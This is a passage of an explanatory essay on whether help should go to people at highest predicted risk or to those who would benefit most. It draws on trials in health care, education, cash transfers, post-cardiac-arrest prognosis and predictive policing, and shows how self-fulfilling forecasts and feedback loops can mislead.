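The programme had improved care outside hospital. In the control group, 27.1% of patients had an outpatient visit within 14 days of going home, and the programme raised that share by 15.3 percentage points, according to J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that helped to fund the trial. After a year the gap between the groups was still 7.5 points. Slides from a webinar hosted by SIREN (2024), a research network on social care and health, show a gain of about 1.25 visits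 per patient over the year, mainly in primary care. The original trial also found that the programme raised the share of patients receiving food assistance by 4.6 percentage points.

The researchers concluded that coordinating care may not be enough for people with such complex needs. That is probably right, but the programme often missed its own targets. The Coalition aimed for a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, and it achieved both for only 28% of patients. More than half had no outpatient visit within two weeks. Some patients had no phone or stable home, and doctors had few free appointments.

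### Who responds to a reminder

Only heavy users of hospitals could join the Camden trial, so it can't show whether other patients would have gained more. Testing risk targeting more fully requires measuring treatment effects across a wide range of risks. The City University of New York and the behavioural design group ideas42 made this possible by running experiments that sent extra texts and emails to randomly chosen community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal student aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

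In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), Athey, Keleher and Spiess used the 2017 experiment, with 25,167 students, to work out which students the colleges should have reminded if they could reach only half. One rule, risk targeting, picked the students with the lowest predicted chance of applying without a reminder. Another picked those whose chance of applying would rise most with a reminder, as estimated by a causal forest, which compares reminded and unreminded students with similar characteristics.

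The researchers could score these rules, though nobody had used them, because reminders had been assigned at random. For each rule, they combined the results of students it would have picked who did get a reminder and students it would have passed over who did not. They scored each rule only on students whose data had not been used to build it.

| How to choose half of the students | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
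|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of applying | Less than a third |
| At random | Half |
| Largest effect estimated by the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect estimated by a simpler model | About 75% |

Targeting the students least likely to apply did worse than picking students at random, and worse even than targeting those most likely to apply without a reminder. Athey and colleagues think a reminder is a weak push that works on students who are already close to applying and does little for the rest. The reminders had less effect, for example, on students who had dropped out by the time the messages went out.

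The simpler model was the most successful. It starts from each student's predicted chance of applying and assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(x) + βT

Here p is the chance of applying, α(x) depends on the student's characteristics, T is 1 for students who get a reminder and 0 for the others, and β is the effect of the reminder. β is the same for everyone, but the gain in percentage points depends on the student's chance of applying without a reminder. If a reminder multiplies the odds by 1.5, a student with a 50% chance rises to 60%, but one with a 5% chance rises only to 7.3%, and one with a 95% chance to 96.6%. Ranking students by the model's predicted gain therefore puts those with middling chances first.

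It is only an approximation, and it could do badly for a different kind of help. It worked best here partly because treatment effects are hard to estimate directly. Even with 25,000 students, the causal forest tended to exaggerate how much the effect varied between them.

The colleges could remind everyone, since messages are cheap and the researchers found no sign that they put anybody off. The outcome, applying by a non-binding deadline, was also modest. The result matters more as a lesson about planning. Before the experiment, one could easily have argued for reminding either the least likely or the most likely students, and a better forecast of who would apply could not have settled the question.

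### Warning labels and advisers

Wisconsin has used risk targeting in its schools since 2012. Its Dropout Early Warning System uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools to predict who will finish high school on time. The state advises schools to attend first to the pupils it labels high-risk, about 11% of the total. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the scores and later outcomes of about 215,000 eighth-graders.

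The system ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. It was less fair between racial groups. Among pupils whose real graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and other pupils had scores closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

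Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the high-risk label helped pupils. They compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the label. These pupils are almost alike, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off should come from the label and whatever help it prompted. The label appeared to raise the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6, so the effect may have been zero. The comparison also can't show whether the label helped pupils far beyond the cut-off, who were at the highest risk.

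The researchers then questioned whether the state needed scores for individual pupils. They built one model from facts about schools and districts alone, and another that added facts about each pupil. Of the 11% of pupils at highest risk according to the school-level model, 68% graduated on time. The figure for the group identified by the fuller model was 61%. If help adds about five percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, both groups would gain equally.

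Much depends on that assumption, which the study could not test across the full range of risk. The pupils picked by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better to help. But struggling pupils at successful schools would lose out. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools are also easier to act on. A state can reduce class sizes or improve buildings at a school. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts.

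The advising trial at Georgia State University had a clearer result, with Liu and colleagues reporting a statistically significant seven-point rise in graduation. The university used data as part of an advising programme, while Wisconsin left schools to decide what to do about a label. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that many of those schools lacked the guidance and resources to do much.

The Georgia State trial is good evidence that predictions can be useful when somebody is ready to act on them. But it tested the data and the advising together. The seven-point gain doesn't show that the students at highest risk benefited most, or that the same advisers would have achieved less with students chosen another way.

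### When the people at highest risk gain most

Risk targeting works well when help removes the same proportion of everyone's risk. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks whatever a patient's starting risk. It lowers a 40% risk to 30%, a gain of ten points, and a 4% risk to 3%, a gain of one. If r is a person's risk without help and k is the proportion that the help prevents:

benefit = k × r

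Risk targeting and benefit targeting then pick the same people, but an agency still has to check that k is roughly constant. In many social programmes, k is probably smaller for the people at highest risk, because the problems that put them at risk also make the help less effective. For example, a nurse who arranges appointments can give only limited help to a patient with nowhere to live.

It is safer to assume that people at very *low* risk gain little. Someone with a 98% chance of graduating can't gain more than two percentage points. An agency can often use a forecast to leave such people out, even when it doesn't know who among the rest would benefit most.

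There is some evidence that help works better for people at higher risk. Liu and colleagues analysed supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, where some defendants await trial at home under conditions such as electronic monitoring. Supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk defendants. But the effect was also larger for White non-Hispanic defendants than for others, so ranking defendants by risk would still give a different order from ranking them by benefit.

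Evidence from an American scheme for unemployed people gives less support to the idea that help works best for those at highest risk. The scheme required people with the highest predicted risk of using up their benefits to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues describe a study of the scheme in which researchers improved on other states' forecasts of how long people would stay on benefits, but the forecasts were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. More accurate predictions of who would be out of work longest would not have identified the people whom the services could get back to work sooner.

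### Why the neediest may still come first

Even if the poorest people gain less from a programme, each dollar they gain may matter more. Economists often express this with a formula for the value of living on an income c:

u(c) = c^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ), or log c when ρ = 1

The number ρ sets how strongly the calculation favours people with less. At ρ = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. In an invented example, a grant could go to either of two households. One lives on $400 a year, and the grant would raise its income by $100. The other lives on $800 and could invest in a business, so its income would rise by $300. The better-off household has the larger calculated gain at ρ = 0 and still does at ρ = 1, where its gain is 0.32 and the poorer household's is 0.22. At ρ = 2 the poorer household has the larger gain, so it should get the grant.

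Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, using data from an experiment in Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly had made one-off payments of about $1,000 to rural households in the experiment, which randomised 653 villages. According to the project summary, *Targeting impact versus deprivation*, the researchers used survey data from almost 5,000 households to estimate how the payments affected consumption, food security, income and assets. They then compared targeting the most deprived households with targeting those the payments would help most.

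Haushofer and colleagues found that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was unattractive by standard measures of social welfare, unless the person deciding had extremely redistributive preferences. In the 2022 version, they had made the slightly stronger claim that it was generally unattractive even for someone with *highly* redistributive preferences. They suggested that the very poorest may sometimes lack the skills or circumstances to make full use of the money. They also showed that simpler prediction models could lead to different conclusions, which is a reason for caution about any single ranking. The finding is a reason not to consider poverty alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring poverty.

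There are also reasons to favour the neediest even if others might gain more. Many people think that those who are worst off have the strongest claim on public help. Choosing people by expected benefit can also disadvantage those who were neglected earlier. If a patient would gain little from a programme because she has no phone and no clinic nearby, ranking by benefit would move her down the list because of problems that public services might have fixed. And an agency without a trial may know treatment effects so imprecisely that need is the more defensible basis for choosing.

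Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons to help the neediest first, but they want agencies to state those reasons openly and not assume that this choice is also the most efficient. An agency that chooses by need also has to measure need accurately. Many American cities used a questionnaire called VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people to house first. Evaluations suggested that it missed some people's vulnerability and led to worse outcomes for certain groups, and its developer announced that cities should phase it out.

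Fairness is little reason for an agency to keep offering the neediest people help that doesn't benefit them. If Camden's sickest patients have the strongest claim to help, the Coalition had good reason to try something else after the trial, such as housing and legal services. Another trial would be needed to test whether those work better for the same patients.

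## Forecasts of death that lead doctors to stop treatment

The Camden programme sent extra help to people with a poor outlook. In intensive care, doctors may instead stop treating patients they expect to die or never wake up.

Forecasts often lead doctors to stop treatment after a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors may restart the heart, but by then the brain has gone short of oxygen, and many patients remain in a coma. According to *Neurological prognostication after cardiac arrest*, a review from October 2026, most patients who survive the initial arrest die later, after doctors withdraw life support because they think the brain is unlikely to recover. Withdrawal can be right, since it can spare a patient more suffering and survival with severe brain damage. But the decision depends on a forecast, and nobody can check that forecast once the patient has died.

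### How a death confirms the forecast

When doctors withdraw life support based on a forecast of a poor outcome, the patient nearly always dies. A researcher who later tests the forecast against the records will count it as correct. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true partly because people acted on it. Stopping treatment can make patients look more hopeless in the records than they were, just as extra treatment made asthmatic patients look safer than they were in the pneumonia records.

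Researchers judge these forecasts largely by the false-positive rate, which is the share of recovered patients whom a test had marked as unlikely to recover. In a hypothetical group of 200 coma patients, 100 have a bad result on a test. If doctors kept treating everyone, 10 of those 100 would recover, and so would 60 of the others. The false-positive rate would be 10 in 70, or 14%. If doctors instead withdrew life support from 90 of the patients with bad results, chosen at random, on average only one of the 100 would recover, and the rate would fall to 1 in 61, or less than 2%. If doctors withdrew it from all 100, the rate would be zero, even if the test were a coin toss.

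Doctors also learn from these deaths. When a young doctor expects a patient to die, and the patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the forecast seems correct.

### What expert reviewers thought

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many of the patients who died might have recovered. It draws on the records of 2,391 patients who were in a coma after resuscitation and were treated at a single centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, while 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery uncertain.

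Of the 1,431 patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, but the paper's summary describes all of them as having died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. The team included the 564 because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis without this being recorded in the registry.

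Three or four specialists from a panel of 38 reviewed each case, including the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | All experts put it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
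| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The 913 patients include everyone to whom even one expert gave a 1% chance of recovery, so the figure is not a count of preventable deaths. The median estimate across all the reviews was below 1%. If each of the 913 had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered. The 203 patients in the bottom row are more worrying, although the experts usually disagreed about them too.

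Elmer and colleagues tested the experts by including 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. No expert put any of these patients' chances below the 25% to 50% band. So the experts could recognise people who were going to do well, but this doesn't show whether a patient they gave 5% really had a 5% chance. The experts could have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the 1,431 had died and because they hadn't found out in their own work what would have happened to such patients with more treatment.

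Expert opinion can show that doctors sometimes withdraw life support from patients whom some specialists don't consider hopeless, but not how many patients would have lived if treatment had continued. The records alone are consistent with almost any answer. 26% of patients had a good outcome, and the share would have been 86% if all 1,431 patients whose life support was withdrawn had recovered.

Treatment may also be withdrawn too early. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a forecast, but half of the 867 withdrawals happened within 76 hours of the arrest. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. But the experts were more pessimistic about patients who had died within 72 hours, so many of the early deaths may have been unavoidable.

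### Patients whose treatment continued

A better test of a forecast is to follow patients whose doctors kept treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 such patients at eight German hospitals. All had been in a coma for at least three days, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst, and 43 of the other 68 had died.

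The team looked at four markers that doctors use to predict a poor outcome. The table gives the number of false alarms among patients who recovered and had a usable result, based on the latest test in each period.

| Marker | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Severely abnormal brain activity (EEG) | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| No response in the brain to nerve stimulation | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
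| High blood level of an enzyme from damaged nerve cells | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

Repeating the tests reduced false positives. When the team used each patient's last result within the 14 days instead of the first, the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 3% for the reflexes and from 10% to zero for the EEG. Combining markers also helped. In the first week, 15 patients had two or more bad markers, and one of them recovered. By the second week, that patient had no bad markers. Within 14 days, 16 patients had two or more, and none recovered.

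Even if one in six such patients could recover, a group of only 16 would contain no recoveries about one time in twenty. The rule also left most cases undecided, since fewer than a quarter of the patients with poor outcomes had two bad markers. Repeatedly scoring patients' behaviour helped with the unclear cases, but a low score wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 9% of those who recovered.

The study also left out 39 patients because their doctors had withdrawn life support within four weeks. Their markers were much worse than those of patients who recovered, and several were worse than those of patients who did badly despite continued care. For 27 of the 30 with complete data, the team's model gave at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues take this as a sign that few of these patients could have recovered.

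That is only partly reassuring. Doctors knew the test results, so we would expect the patients from whom they withdrew treatment to have bad markers, whether or not those patients could have recovered. The argument works only if the markers mean the same for the 39 as for the 101, and few of the 101 had markers that bad. Doctors may also have treated some of the 101 less intensively because of their test results, and the study did not systematically record later limits on treatment.

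Larger groups of patients in South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely withdraw life-sustaining treatment, provide stronger evidence. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared them with patients from two international trials that allowed withdrawal. Of the Korean and Italian patients, 413 met at least two of the European guidelines' criteria for a poor prognosis, and none of these 413 had a good outcome after six months. This makes it very unlikely that many patients who meet the criteria would recover well if doctors kept treating them.

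The results differ for patients with an unclear prognosis. The trials included 497 people whose doctors had withdrawn life support after the recommended 72 hours because they expected severe brain damage. Only 303 of them met two or more criteria. Lagebrant and colleagues matched as many of the 497 as they could to Korean or Italian patients who met the same number of criteria and had a similar estimated chance of having life support withdrawn. At most one of the matched trial patients had a good outcome, compared with 18% of the matched Korean patients and 26% of the Italian ones.

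The paper's summary gives those percentages for patients with an unclear prognosis, but the detailed results give them for all matched patients. Nobody with two or more bad criteria did well, so every good outcome was among the rest. By a rough calculation from the paper's counts, about 37% of the Korean patients with an unclear prognosis and 46% of the Italian ones had a good outcome.

These figures probably overstate the harm from withdrawing treatment. Doctors in the trials may have seen signs of a poor outlook that weren't recorded, and the patients came from different countries and had different kinds of cardiac arrest. When the team matched patients from each full study, whether or not doctors had withdrawn treatment, about 31% to 32% in both groups had good outcomes. But that comparison could easily miss a real loss, because the team estimated that about 88 of the 497 patients would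 have had a good outcome with continued treatment, and 88 is only about 3% of everyone eligible in the trials.

Continued treatment can also lead to an outcome that families may reasonably not want. Among the matched patients with two or more bad criteria, 15% of the Koreans and 25% of the Italians survived, all with severe disability. Families may therefore choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible. The evidence supports trusting a forecast based on several bad markers, and waiting when the results are mixed. Some newer research already includes a waiting period. Under the protocol in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, doctors should not withdraw life support for neurological reasons alone in the first 72 hours.

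### How a harmful rule can improve a model's score

Computer models can cause the same problem when hospitals use them to decide who gets treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can harm patients even if it still ranks them well after a hospital introduces it, so checking the ranking is not enough to show that the model is safe.

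They consider a model f that uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, x, to predict the chance of an outcome such as survival. Before the model arrived, doctors treated everybody or nobody. The new rule, written π, gives treatment (1) only to patients whose forecast is above a cutoff λ:

π(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose doctors treat two groups of 100 patients, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B survive. The model predicts these rates correctly. The hospital then decides to treat only patients with a better than even chance of survival, so group B goes untreated and its survival rate falls to 20%.

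With only one yes-or-no fact, the model's AUC is the average of two shares, van Amsterdam and colleagues show. Here these are the share of survivors who are in group A and the share of deaths that are in group B. Before the rule, 100 people survive, 60 of them in group A, and 100 die, 60 of them in group B:

AUC before = ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

Under the rule, 80 people survive, 60 of them in group A, and 120 die, 80 of them in group B:

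AUC after = ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) ≈ 0.71

Twenty more people have died, and the model's score has gone up even though the model has not changed. The rule has widened the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 40, which makes them easier to tell apart.

The paper's own example is a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It keeps the treatment for the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital takes the treatment away from the people who were benefiting from it. In practice, doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

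van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC will stay the same or rise whenever a rule of this kind reserves treatment for patients with a good forecast and the treatment harms neither group. The rule does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting, or gives it to a group that the treatment makes worse. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past records, so testing it on another hospital's old data would not reveal the danger. In simulations, the team found harmful rules that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

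A rule that helps patients can also lower the model's AUC. For example, a hospital might use a model to separate untreated patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack from those with a 20% risk, then give the higher-risk group a drug that cuts their risk to 25%. The AUC would fall from 0.62 to 0.54 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A manager who looked only at the AUC might scrap a programme that prevented 15 heart attacks for every hundred people treated.

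To tell harm from benefit, a hospital would need to know whom it used to treat and whom it treats now.

| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor forecast | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
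| Patients with a poor forecast | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The purpose of a model can change after a hospital buys it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a tool that predicts who will recover badly from a knee replacement. Doctors plan to give those patients intensive physiotherapy, but places are limited, so the hospital gives those places to the patients with the best forecasts instead. The others then recover more slowly, and their forecasts appear accurate.

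### When the forecasts stay correct

Checking the model's calibration would have exposed the problem in groups A and B, because the model predicted that 40% of group B would survive and only 20% did. In their second main result, van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model is not useful for deciding on treatment if it passes this test both before and after a hospital starts using it.

The reasoning is short. If the model was calibrated before, its forecast for each group equals that group's survival rate under the old policy. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same forecast equals the survival rate under the new policy. So the two survival rates must be equal. For any group whose treatment changed, this means that

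P(Y₁ = 1 | x) = P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

where Y₁ is the outcome with treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it. Either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

"Not useful" is too strong if people care about anything besides the predicted outcome. If radiotherapy did nothing for some patients' survival, a model that led doctors to stop giving it to them would stay perfectly calibrated and spare them the side effects. The same is true of withdrawing life support from someone who would have died anyway. The theorem shows only that a model can't improve survival, or whatever else it predicts, while its forecasts stay correct.

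Retraining can correct a model's calibration without fixing the harm. If the hospital updates its model with the latest records, the new version will predict 20% survival for group B, which will be accurate as long as group B goes untreated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so these patients die without it, and the retrained model then predicts 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some such patients, the hospital's records would not show it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts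 influenced, but a hospital that never makes exceptions would have few other outcomes to learn from.

### What a hospital would have to monitor

The theorems greatly simplify real medicine by assuming a single yes-or-no fact about each patient, a fixed cutoff, an unchanged mix of patients and an earlier policy that treated everybody alike. The last assumption fails for cardiac arrest, because doctors were already withdrawing life support from some patients based on the same tests that a model would use. A model trained on those records would start with an inflated AUC, and the table above couldn't show whether using it did harm. The proofs show that a good score after deployment is compatible with harm, but not how often this happens. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, told the Science Media Centre in April 2025 that the NHS did not use such prediction models very widely.

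The result still matters for regulation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that American and European medicines regulators' guidance on AI mostly emphasizes monitoring predictive performance, which is not enough to catch a harmful self-fulfilling prediction. They want hospitals to look at how treatment decisions and patients' outcomes change. Comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced is a start, but other things may have changed at the same time. They think the best test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, much as the pneumonia researchers suggested in 1997.

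Until there is such a trial, a hospital that uses forecasts after cardiac arrest could at least record when doctors withdrew life support, which test results they had by then, and whether they had repeated the tests. Reviewers could then easily find withdrawals made in the first 72 hours or with fewer than two bad markers, which they couldn't identify from the AUC or the death rate.

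## Predictive policing and the data that patrols create

When doctors withdraw life support because of a forecast, the patient's death makes the forecast look correct. Police patrols can also make crime forecasts look correct, because officers record offences in the places they visit and miss them elsewhere. A police force that uses those records to decide where to patrol next creates a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data later used to train or judge it.

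Researchers have shown in simulations that these feedback loops can keep sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the real crime rates. Much less evidence comes from cities where police used the software, and some of it conflicts with the simulation results.

### How PredPol forecasts crime

PredPol grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California. It became the most widely used forecasting software in American policing, according to R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review from an American think tank. PredPol scores places, not people. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe its method, which seismologists first used to forecast earthquake aftershocks. The software divides a city into boxes about 150 metres across and estimates the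 rate of crime in each box n at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's long-term crime rate, estimated from the past year. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ, each of which temporarily raises the expected rate. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off in the model, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. In the Los Angeles trials, officers got a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

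The formula has no term for how often police were in the box. Suppose officers found five drug deals in fifty visits to one box and five in five visits to another. If they found them on the same dates, the model would give both boxes the same risk. Mohler and colleagues suggest that future models might need to include the times and places of patrols.

How much this matters depends on how a crime gets into the records. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, and they can do so wherever the patrols are. Officers discover most drug offences themselves, so the records depend heavily on where they look. (Benefit agencies have the same problem with fraud, which they find only among the people they investigate.)

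### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where people used drugs. They based the estimate on a national health survey and a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

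Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity arose without a feedback loop. Recorded drug crime was a proxy label for drug use, much as cost was a proxy label for illness in the care-management software, and the algorithm reproduced the difference between recorded crime and drug use.

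To study feedback, they ran a second simulation in which police recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm used those records in the next day's forecast. It predicted a growing share of the city's crime in the places it was already targeting. The simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime, but the 20% increase was assumed rather than measured.

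PredPol told Mic that it did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not involve any actual PredPol predictions. Both points limit what the study shows about the company's product. Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified terms. The distinction probably matters little for drug offences, since buyers and sellers rarely call the police.

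### One officer and two neighbourhoods

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a small mathematical model to explain the loop. One officer covers two areas, A and B, where police have so far recorded n_A and n_B crimes. Each day the officer goes to A with probability

p = n_A / (n_A + n_B)

and otherwise goes to B. A visit to A turns up a crime with probability λ_A, and a visit to B with probability λ_B. Each discovered crime adds one to that area's count. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a game in which a player draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

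Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. To add a record in A, the officer has to go there and then find something, which has probability pλ_A. For B the probability is (1 − p)λ_B. So the chance that the next new record comes from A is

pλ_A / (pλ_A + (1 − p)λ_B)

If the crime rates are equal, λ_A and λ_B cancel and the answer is p. On average, new records then arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, so nothing moves the patrols towards an even split. A's share eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If police start with 60 records from A and 40 from B, A's final share will average 60% and fall between about 50% and 69% in 95% of cases. If they start with one record from each, every final split is equally likely.

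Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B has 11/21 of the crime, or 52.4%, so it should get the same share of the patrols. The table shows how many of the new records come from B, depending on its share of the old ones. The last column uses a correction explained below.

| B's share of old records | B's share of new records | B's share of new records after correction |
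|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

Without the correction, B's share of the new records is always slightly above its share of the old ones, so its total share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

The drift can be very slow, though. By a rough calculation from the same formulas, if each area starts with 100 records, B's share reaches 60% only after about 14,000 more discoveries, which would take this officer more than 300 years. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more. It is also faster when the model discards old records, because each new discovery then makes up more of the total.

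The team also simulated areas of Oakland, using Lum and Isaac's data and letting old records gradually disappear. One area started with 609 recorded incidents and another with 7, although estimated drug use in the second was about 64% of that in the first. In proportion to estimated drug use, the first area should have received 61% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over runs of 1,000 days.

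### Correcting for where police looked

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the discoveries. When the officer finds a crime in A, the police add it to the data with a probability equal to B's share of the records, 1 − p. When the officer finds one in B, they add it with probability p. The chances of a new record on any day are then

A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

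Both expressions contain p(1 − p), which cancels when one is divided by the other, leaving the ratio of λ_A to λ_B. New records now arrive in the true proportions, however lopsided the old ones are. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police discard 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

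This correction only filters the data going in, so a police force could use it without changing its forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated year-long runs. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct rates, whereas the filtered forecasts still fluctuated but stayed around the correct rates.

The filter adjusts for how often police visit an area, but not for what they do there. If officers search twice as many people per visit in A, they will discover more of its crime, and the corrected data will still exaggerate A's share. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries don't track the true crime rate.

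### What residents' reports change

Residents report crime in both areas, wherever the officer is. If they are equally likely to report it in both, their reports bring the records closer to the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the model and found that they reduce the runaway effect but can't remove it.

The remaining error is sometimes small. With reports and discoveries weighted equally, their equation gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the example above, close to the correct 52.4%. For the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, it gives the busier one about 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. Police can remove the rest of this error by filtering only the discoveries and counting every report from both areas.

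All this assumes equal reporting, which is often unrealistic. Some victims don't call the police, and the police don't record every complaint. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police were more likely to record complaints from middle-class residents and tended to reject those from the white working class. Racially mixed communities there were less willing to report crimes.

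Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova studied this problem in 2021 with a simulation of Bogotá. Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos had already built a PredPol-type model for the city in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018). *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method used by Akpinar's team. They generated artificial crimes and adjusted them to match how often people in each district were victims. They then removed crimes according to how often victims in each district contacted the police.

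Both a PredPol-type model and a simple moving average predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. The simulation included no patrols, so feedback could not have caused the error. If two districts have 100 burglaries each, and victims report 80 in one and 40 in the other, a model trained on reports will rate the first as twice as dangerous. The urn correction can't help, because the police never learned of the missing burglaries. The harm also differs from that in Oakland, since people in the second district get too little protection.

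Comparing crime records between similar areas can reveal places where reporting looks unusual. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes this kind of audit, but warns that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

### Old and new methods in Baltimore

A police force that gives up predictive software still has to decide where to patrol. Many forces use hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols where recent crimes cluster. Semsar and colleagues compared this approach with PredPol's method in a simulation of Baltimore.

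The researchers started with the city's real crime records and simulated 300 days of patrols from 1 January 2019. They tested one hot-spot method that used the past month's records and another that used a year or more. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had a 75% chance, and so on. Each method then used the detected crimes to place the next day's patrols. The researchers tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

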